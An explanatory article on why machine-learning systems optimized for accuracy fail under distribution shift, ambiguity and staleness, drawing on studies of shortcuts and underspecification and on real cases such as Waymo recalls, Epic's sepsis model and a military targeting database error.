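# Why AI systems tuned for accuracy fail on ambiguous, outdated or unfamiliar data

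## What does it mean for an AI system to be brittle?

A brittle AI system works well under certain conditions and fails badly outside them. The complaint is mostly about machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called the model, learns the rules of a task from examples instead of having developers write them out. Developers adjust the model until it scores well on a chosen measure, a process called optimization. The measure is usually accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

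Tuning a model hard for one set of conditions may make it worse under all others, or it may have no effect on how it performs under them. To find out which is true, we need to know what counts as a failure outside the training conditions, but people use the word "brittle" for several different things.

### Training on a sample

Training starts from a sample: photographs with the label "cat" or "dog", say, or old emails that someone has sorted into spam and not spam. A formula called the loss function gives each of the model's answers a number for how bad it is, and training changes the model step by step so as to bring the average of these numbers down. In symbols, it looks for the model $f$ that minimizes

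$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct answer and $l$ the loss. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. What developers actually want to lower is the risk, the average loss over the whole population of cases. Since nobody can collect the whole population, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, developers lower the average on the sample and hope that the other average follows.

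It is reasonable to hope that a system will stay accurate on new data from the same source as its training data, and developers can check this. They hold back some examples as a test set and measure the error rate on them. With 10,000 previously unused examples, the measured rate should be within about one percentage point of the true rate, with 95% confidence. The usual assumption in machine learning is that future data will also come from this source, or be "in-distribution". Data from a different source are "out-of-distribution", and a test score doesn't guarantee accuracy on them.

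The assumption can fail as early as data collection. The textbook gives a first-hand account of a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used students from a university campus as its healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption as well as in disease. It would have scored very well on a test set from the same blood samples, but sick and healthy people among the real patients would not have differed in all those other ways.

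### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a developer trained a system on and the data it encounters in use. No method helps if that difference can be anything. For example, if everyone started calling cats dogs and dogs cats tomorrow, the photographs would look the same as before, so nothing in them could show that every answer was now wrong. Researchers therefore study shifts in which one part of the problem changes and another stays the same.

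In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a model trained only on photographs of cats and dogs may fail to recognize a cartoon cat, even though the correct label is still "cat". In milder cases, the training data include some cartoons and the new data include more, so developers can give the training cartoons extra weight. They can't do this if the training data include no cartoons, which is the case people usually have in mind when they call data unfamiliar.

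In label shift, the share of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. The standard example is a disease that becomes rarer while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of sick patients and mistakenly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, 90% of its flags are right. In a population of 1,000 people of whom 50 are sick, it flags 45 sick people and 95 healthy ones, so only about a third of its flags are right. Its accuracy is 90% in both settings, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the difference.

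Concept drift means that the right answer for the same input changes over time. A photograph of a coat may deserve the label "fashionable" one year and not the next. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meanings of job titles also change. The textbook calls this concept shift and includes differences between places, such as the different words for soft drinks across American regions. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that researchers who work on data streams commonly use "concept drift" for any kind of change.

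A shift can be small. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, can encounter one when a database returns its columns in a new order or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". These are cases of covariate shift because the input changes but the right action stays the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with changes of this sort.

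### Stale models and ambiguous inputs

Staleness is shift caused by the passage of time, and it can take any of the three forms. A traffic camera's lens wears and its pictures slowly get worse (covariate shift), a disease becomes rarer (label shift), or fashions change (concept drift). The model stays as it was when training ended, so a shop's recommendation system that did well all winter keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas.

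Ambiguity is a different problem because it can occur without any shift in the data. An input is ambiguous if informed people could reasonably give different answers to it, like a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) define a classification input $x$ as truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$. These probabilities are properties of the problem, not of any model, so even a perfectly trained expert would be unsure. Taken literally, this definition is broad, since it includes inputs with a one-in-a-million chance of a second answer.

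Their example of a cancer detector for ultrasound images illustrates the differences between the cases well. One image shows an implant, which rarely appeared in the training data, and the model mistakes it for a sign of disease. This input is unfamiliar to the model, but a human expert could label it correctly. Another image is ordinary but ambiguous because it does not contain enough information to decide whether the patient has cancer, so the system should output a probability. A third image is not an ultrasound, and the system should reject it.

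A low accuracy score can reflect ambiguous data rather than a brittle model. Suppose that 60% of patients whose images look alike have cancer. The best possible yes-or-no answer for these patients is right 60% of the time, both now and next year. The 40% error rate is not a sign of brittleness, and more training data will not reduce it, whereas fresh data can help a model that is out of date. A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which problem it has. Weiss and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf classifier on 10,000 handwritten digits from a standard test set and inspected by hand the 300 images on which it was least certain. They identified 18 as possibly ambiguous. Many of the others either showed a clear digit that the model was uncertain about or did not show a valid digit.

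### Is AI brittle in the first place?

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) takes brittleness to imply that a component performs very well within some bounds and breaks readily when something exceeds them. He doubts that the word fits modern neural networks, arguing that neither property is as clear in them as people usually suggest.

Lohn argues against the first part by comparing AI systems with the standards engineers use to certify aircraft, cars and power plants. Many safety standards set integrity levels, which are roughly tolerable failure rates. For equipment that runs only occasionally, one general industrial standard has levels ranging from one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000. The best image classifiers of 2020 correctly labelled between 80 and 90% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with their first guess, and somewhat under 100% with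 five guesses. They failed more than once in 100 uses, so they reached only the lowest level. Classifiers fall much further short of the standards for continuous operation. A classifier that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, the most lenient rate in Lohn's table for aviation.

Lohn concedes that this may be an unfair goal. ImageNet classifiers already beat people at the task, and engineers have spent a century designing critical systems around fallible people. They also know how to build reliable systems from less reliable parts. But a component that fails once in 50 uses under ideal conditions can cause an accident without any shift in the data, and calling it brittle misdescribes its fault. Models built since 2020 have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models as agents on two benchmarks and found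 that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their reliability score also counts whether an agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task and whether its confidence indicates how likely it is to be right, and they single out these two areas for urgent research. Their result therefore supports Lohn's first objection better than it supports the claim that the models are brittle.

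Lohn ran an experiment to challenge the second part. He degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering parts of the image, each at ten strengths. He then tested five image networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually rather than collapsing, though in some cases it fell quickly. Under one kind of blur, it declined in nearly a straight line and levelled off far above chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch that hid the same share of the image.

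For speech, Lohn used published results for a recognizer called Deep Speech 2. It got 3.1% of words wrong on the easiest set of read newspaper text, compared with 5.0% for human transcribers. On real noisy recordings, it got 21.6% wrong and the humans got 11.8% wrong. The machine's performance fell more than the humans', but neither failed completely. Lohn points out that some of the accents and noises tested may have been in the training data, which would make the test easier. He ran no human comparison for images, so he had no measurement to support his remark that the decline is "not so starkly different from humans."

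*Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite pattern, sharp "cliffs" where performance degrades catastrophically with little warning. It offers no measurements in support, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lohn's curves are averages over 1,000 pictures, and an average can fall smoothly even though the answer for each picture flips from right to wrong at some point. A person who uses the system relies on its answers to individual pictures. An experimenter can also increase blur or darkness gradually, whereas a new hospital or a form with its fields in a different order changes the data all at once.

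Lohn also leaves deliberate attacks out of his account of brittleness. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes deliberately chosen to cause an error, can defeat many models. He observes that any car enthusiast can drain a car's brake fluid, but nobody calls cars brittle for that reason.

### Drop or level

Robustness is the opposite of brittleness. Two obvious ways to measure it are how far accuracy drops when conditions change and how high it remains afterward. These measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A falls from 95% to 70%, model B from 90% to 78%, and model C from 97% to 80%. B is more robust than A by both measures, because it loses less accuracy and ends higher. But C ends higher than B despite losing 17 points to B's 12, so B is more robust by the first measure and C by the second.

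| Model | Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept | Errors grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 25 | 74% | 6.0 |
| B | 90% | 78% | 12 | 87% | 2.2 |
| C | 97% | 80% | 17 | 82% | 6.7 |

C is the most robust of the three if we compare accuracy after the drop, but it comes second to B if we compare percentage points lost. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as the share of accuracy kept, capped at 1, which gives the same order as points lost. C comes last if we compare the proportional increase in errors, because its error rate rises nearly sevenfold, from 3% to 20%.

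In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on changed data with one that falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust because its accuracy drops less, even though it scores lower on the changed data. They argue that a high score on changed data may only reflect a high score on the original data, and they want robustness to mean something beyond that. But a small drop doesn't always indicate a good model, since one that guesses at random between cat and dog is right half the time on both sets of data and shows no drop at all.

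Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage, such as snow, blur and pixelation, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. Error on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet, an early image network, to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50. Error on damaged images also fell, to about 77% of AlexNet's on the paper's standardized scale, a clear improvement in overall performance. But when they subtracted each network's error on clean images to isolate the decline caused by damage, the gain disappeared, and ResNet-50 appeared slightly less robust than AlexNet.

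Which measure to use depends on what one wants to know. Someone choosing a model should take C, which beats B both inside and outside, and therefore under any mixture of the two. A gives more right answers overall than B as long as fewer than about 38% of cases come from outside. Someone who has only a laboratory score and wants to know how misleading it could be should look at the drop, and would be safest with B.

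### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that accuracy makes AI brittle may mean any of three things:

1. Accuracy falls outside training conditions.
2. Higher accuracy inside does not carry over to the outside.
3. Pushing accuracy up lowers performance outside.

Suppose a developer trains a model further, and its accuracy on the kind of data it was tuned for rises from 90% to 95%. Its accuracy on other data was 78% before the extra training. If that rises to 81%, the model has improved on both, although the gap between them has widened from 12 to 14 points. If it stays at 78%, the gap has widened and the model has not improved on other data. Only if it falls, say to 72%, has the extra training made the model worse on other data.

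Supporting the first claim requires two scores for the same model and some assurance that the second test is not simply harder. Thick fog makes driving harder for everybody, and Jensen and colleagues point out that even a theoretically optimal system can do worse after a change. Taori and colleagues addressed this by using test sets whose labels people had checked. For ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test, they also cited evidence that people score about as well on the new images as on the old. All 78 models trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way scored lower on the new images. Since people did not, greater difficulty is a poor explanation for the drop.

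The second claim can't be tested with one model, and comparing only two can mislead. Models A and B seem to confirm it, since A is better inside and worse outside, but B and C seem to refute it. Settling the matter would take inside and outside scores for many models, to see whether those that do better inside also do better outside. With enough models, one can also estimate the outside score to expect from a given inside score. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its actual outside score exceeds that estimate.

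The third claim is the hardest to establish because it is about cause and effect. A and B may differ in their training data, size or design, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of optimization. The evidence has to come from following one model through training, or from comparing copies that differ only in how far researchers optimized them for accuracy. Accuracy on outside data also has to fall. If a developer turned B into C by further training, the drop would widen from 12 points to 17, and the developer could report that optimization had made the model more brittle, even though its accuracy on outside data had risen from 78% to 80%.

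## What has gone wrong in systems already in use?

Failures in use are weak evidence on whether optimization makes systems brittle, because several things have usually changed at once. They are better evidence of where faults lie, which is often outside the model. Sometimes the model received bad data, someone set a poor alarm threshold, or managers relied on the system in ways it couldn't support.

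### Driverless taxis

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them crowded the intersection outside his apartment.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests. According to the company, its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car may also send a request for confirmation before it goes ahead. Waymo had introduced these checks when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that some waited in traffic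 for a reply.

If this account is right, the main fault was in a procedure. Referring doubtful cases for confirmation is a sensible safeguard when they arrive a few at a time, but a power cut makes them all arrive together, and managers are responsible for planning for that. The account is the company's own, however, and it omits how many cars stalled and how long they waited. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about outages so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should keep more streets clear, though it should also reduce the number of checks on the software's decisions.

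A different fault came to light on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, which for a driverless fleet mostly means changing the software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a defect in which a car on a faster road may slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The software had recognized the hazard but responded to it wrongly. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that every affected car had an interim update by the day of the incident. Waymo still paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

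The best-documented failures happened at freeway construction sites. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on April 11 and 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction. Waymo gives the cause as wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Failing to recognize a closure would be expected of a model that meets an unfamiliar layout of signs and cones, while ranking a recognized closure below other dangers is a flaw in how the software weighs risks. It is unclear from the filing which of these occurred.

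Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and updated all of them by June 29, but the failures recurred. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway rides in other states too. Later that month, it filed another recall for closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries and puts the recall at 4,488 cars, but The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two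 NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871.

Waymo's safety committee reviewed the spring construction incidents within days, but outsiders were the first to notice a problem with how its cars responded to school buses. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus. The regulator opened an investigation in October, citing a media report of a car that had failed to remain stopped for a school bus. Waymo announced a recall in December, according to Michigan Public (2025).

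None of these documents explains what Waymo trained its software to maximize. The cars failed under certain conditions, and in the freeway case failed again after a repair, but the documents don't show that tuning for ordinary driving made them worse at handling closures or floods.

### A target list ten years out of date

On February 28, 2026, an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed 165 people according to *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026), and more than 170 according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A preliminary military investigation traced the strike to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade.

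Critics have argued that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors in the war, in which the American military struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Santoro disagrees about Minab, arguing that a person using the same database would have reached the same conclusion. On his account, the fault was in the input data, and a more accurate model would not have corrected it. He seems right about the classification, but speed matters too, since a military that selects targets faster has less time to check each one. Some targeting experts therefore want more automation. They hope that automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to review, The Decoder reports.

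### Epic's sepsis alarm

Santoro puts a hospital system for predicting sepsis in the same category as Minab, but his explanation is less convincing here. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The model alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

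In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, but Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

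With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis, and in most of those, clinicians had already given antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had not treated promptly, so staff would have had to investigate about 38 flagged stays to find one of them. Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. These figures imply that the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, while a model that never raised an alarm would have been right for 93%.

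Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up. In its statement to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that they had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. But Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* confirms that the health system did use a threshold of 6. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a poor threshold can explain the number of alerts but not the AUC of 0.63.

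Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) later tested the same version in two county emergency departments, in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. At a threshold of 6, which they describe as Epic's recommendation, the model caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero. Other evidence is more favorable. Epic pointed to a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, where the model was more accurate than the existing warning score, and Healthcare Innovation mentions a study of 11,500 patients that linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

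Santoro blames incomplete and badly coded patient records at the hospital. The people who studied the model mostly blame the way Epic built it. MedCity News (2021) reports that the model learned from billing codes, with the onset of sepsis set at the moment a clinician intervened. Its target was therefore closer to "patients who will be billed for sepsis" than to patients who are developing it. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and attributed the dispute to the definition of onset (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

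The model's inputs included antibiotics, which patients often receive because a doctor already suspects sepsis. This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. When researchers gave the model only data from before any treatment or test, it did no better than a coin toss, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore does not isolate the effect of moving the model to a new hospital, because what it was asked to predict also changed.

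The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. COVID-19 then changed the mix of patients at every hospital within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but not the rise in the total number of alerts. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the additional alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill.

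Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared both versions at four health systems over 227,091 hospital visits. The new version was better at every site and every threshold, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

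| Health system | AUC, version 2 | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis visits excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A threshold that works well at one hospital can work poorly at another. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would detect well under 60% of its cases. The exclusions in the last column also make the model look better than it is, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, when its scores are unreliable without a blood count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another evaluation of the second version, found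 an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once but 0.62 when each prediction counted separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Here a more accurate model did better at every site, including the hard ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea that improving accuracy reduces robustness, because each hospital had tuned the model on its own patients and the study had no version without this tuning for comparison. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

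### A missile detector and a house buyer

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One in December 2021, reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental US Air Force targeting program that was not in service. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. This is perhaps the most quoted example of brittle AI, usually described as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%, but the 90% was the program's confidence while it was making these errors. Simpson did not give its accuracy with the first sensor, so the size of the drop is unknown from his account.

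The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which of them caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, likewise said in the article that brittleness results when training images come mostly from one vantage point. Armies have trouble correcting this because they can't photograph an opponent's missiles from every side. The false confidence is worse than the low accuracy, since users would at least have had a warning if the program had reported 25% confidence.

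Zillow, an American property website, used its own money to buy houses at prices based on its model's forecasts of what they would sell for. It announced the end of the program in November 2021, saying that house prices had proved too unpredictable. Forecasts often fail when a market moves, but a company loses only as much as it stakes on them, and Zillow's managers decided to buy houses in large numbers.

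### Missing denominators

Thirteen Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in just over five weeks in the spring of 2026. The company was then providing more than half a million trips a week, by its own figure in International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, or roughly 200,000 trips per entry. That rate doesn't show how often the cars mishandled closures, because most trips never come near a closed freeway lane. Calculating that share would require a count of the closures the cars encountered, which the recall filing doesn't include. Without that count, it is also impossible to tell whether the June update failed or worked most of the time and left a few errors.

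The number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but crashes per million miles are falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Failures also attract more attention than successes. Passers-by film a row of stalled taxis but not a car that stops at a dark signal and drives on. The figure of 7,000 successful crossings comes from a company with an interest in publishing it. Some failures go unnoticed, as when a sepsis alarm misses a patient and nothing at the bedside reveals the mistake. The Michigan researchers could count the misses because they examined every stay in their sample, with or without an alert. Most case reports lack such a sample, so they overrepresent sudden, visible failures, and a collection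 of them can't establish whether more accurate systems fail more often than less accurate ones.

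## What does a model trained for accuracy learn that fails elsewhere?

In an experiment, researchers can change one cue in the data and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible with a system in use. Many such experiments have looked at shortcuts like the antibiotics in Epic's sepsis model. They show that a model sometimes learns a shortcut because it is the most accurate rule available, and sometimes uses one even though accuracy doesn't require it.

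### When the shortcut is the most accurate rule

Suppose a developer trains a model to tell cows from camels, using equal numbers of photographs of each. The animal's shape gives the right answer in 90% of the training photographs, perhaps because some animals are half hidden. The background gives the right answer in 95%, since most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Among cows and among camels, the errors of the two cues are independent.

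Both cues are right in 85.5% of the photographs and both are wrong in 0.5%. They conflict in the other 14%, where the background is right about two times in three (9.5% of all photographs, against 4.5% for the shape). The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the background every time. The shape then never changes the model's answer, but it can still affect the model's confidence, which should be about 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they conflict.

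| Rule | Accuracy in training conditions | Background uninformative | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Follow the shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A model that follows the background instead of the shape is five points more accurate in training conditions, but 40 points less accurate where the background carries no information, and 85 points less accurate where most cows stand on sand and most camels on grass. This is a clear case of the third claim, that raising accuracy in training conditions lowers performance outside them, and more photographs of the same kind would not help. But the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on these numbers. If clearer photographs made the shape right 96% of the time, the most accurate rule would follow the shape, and the conflict would disappear.

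D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call cases like this structural failures in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, possibly using information that the photograph didn't contain, so the most accurate model had to use the ink. In practice the network would be helping to make the diagnosis, so there would be no ink in the photograph.

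They argue that many perception tasks are different because the relevant part of the picture gives the answer with near certainty, so a model could score just as well without the shortcut.

### Equal scores, different models

One explanation for why models learn shortcuts is underspecification, which means that many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. A developer who selects only on the test score cannot tell them apart and gets whichever one the training run happens to produce.

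A simple epidemic model shows how this works. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. The early case counts reveal this difference but neither number separately. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ grows at 0.3 a day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$. Yet at the peak, the first infects about 23% of the population at once and the second about 40%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data from different starting values, some of the fits predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

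To look for the same problem in neural networks, the researchers trained a model many times and changed only the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes arbitrary choices, such as the starting values of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They then gave the models stress tests, which check for behavior that the standard test doesn't cover.

Their 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image network, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Any two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of that increase comes from which objects ObjectNet includes, since the copies disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet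 photographs of the same classes.

The seed doesn't explain most of the damage, however, because all the copies did badly on pixelated images, and the differences among them are small beside an average fall of 56 points. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed produces only a few of the models a developer could have ended up with, so their method understates the problem. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that there is an equally accurate ResNet-50 that does well on pixelated images.

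Results from medical models support the same conclusion, but with less data. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing network to a narrower task. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Two models had almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten models for skin conditions also varied in accuracy within some skin types, but only one of the four types tested showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence.

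For language, the researchers trained BERT, a Google language model, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. All 100 models did about equally well at rating how similar two sentences are, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and human ones. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other occupations. They compared the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each occupation in the United States, and the correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the equivalent correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with weak gender associations scored about as well as models with strong ones,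 so accuracy evidently didn't require the stereotype.

The clinical experiment used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Fifteen models of three designs had similar scores on the standard test. Doctors order extra tests, often at unusual hours, for patients they are already worried about, so a model can learn from the ordering pattern instead of the patient's condition. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. In a preliminary trial, a model trained without any timestamps did as well on the standard test as the others, so relying on timestamps seems to have added no accuracy.

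D'Amour and colleagues also found that the standard score was a poor guide to stress-test scores within each group of models. Among 1,000 genetic models for predicting eye pressure, for instance, the correlation between performance on British patients and on others was only 0.135. But they had chosen models with nearly equal standard scores, and differences that small can't predict much. Large gains in accuracy can carry over. Their other image network, which was larger and was trained on far more images, scored 86.2% on ImageNet and did better than ResNet-50 on every stress test they report, including ObjectNet, where it scored 52% against ResNet-50's 26%.

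Žliobaitė (2026) points out in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that underspecification is a greater concern when scientists use a model as a measuring instrument. Two thermometers with learned calibration may both pass the usual accuracy checks and still disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. A physicist would treat this disagreement as a failed measurement rather than noise.

### Why training favors simple cues

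Training appears to make models rely on some cues more often than others, even when either kind would make them equally accurate. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied this with pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a car with every 0 and a truck with every 1. Either half was enough to classify nearly every picture. One of the networks could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue.

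Shah and colleagues trained four networks on pictures that each combined a digit with a car or truck, and all four used only the digits. Randomly swapping the vehicles left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, but randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The researchers count a cue as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that cue allows. By this measure, the digits are simpler than the vehicles.

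In another experiment, the simple cue was also the less accurate one. Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which the simple cue gave the right answer 95% of the time with one straight cut, while each of several other cues was always right but needed six cuts. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it scored about 95% on test data and fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled that cue. Unlike in the cows and camels example, the shortcut lowered accuracy even on data like the training data, so the problem was that training failed to find the most accurate rule.

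These results come from data that no one would meet in practice. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly artificial images because features are hard to define precisely in ordinary ones. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that shortcuts in real photographs are usually the simple cues, but they did not measure this. Simplicity bias may also do harm where there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a model can perform worse for one group than another, even with balanced data, just because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

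Simplicity can't be the whole explanation either, because a model can use the background even when the shape is always right and just as simple to use. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this problem in linear classifiers, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results, and found two causes.

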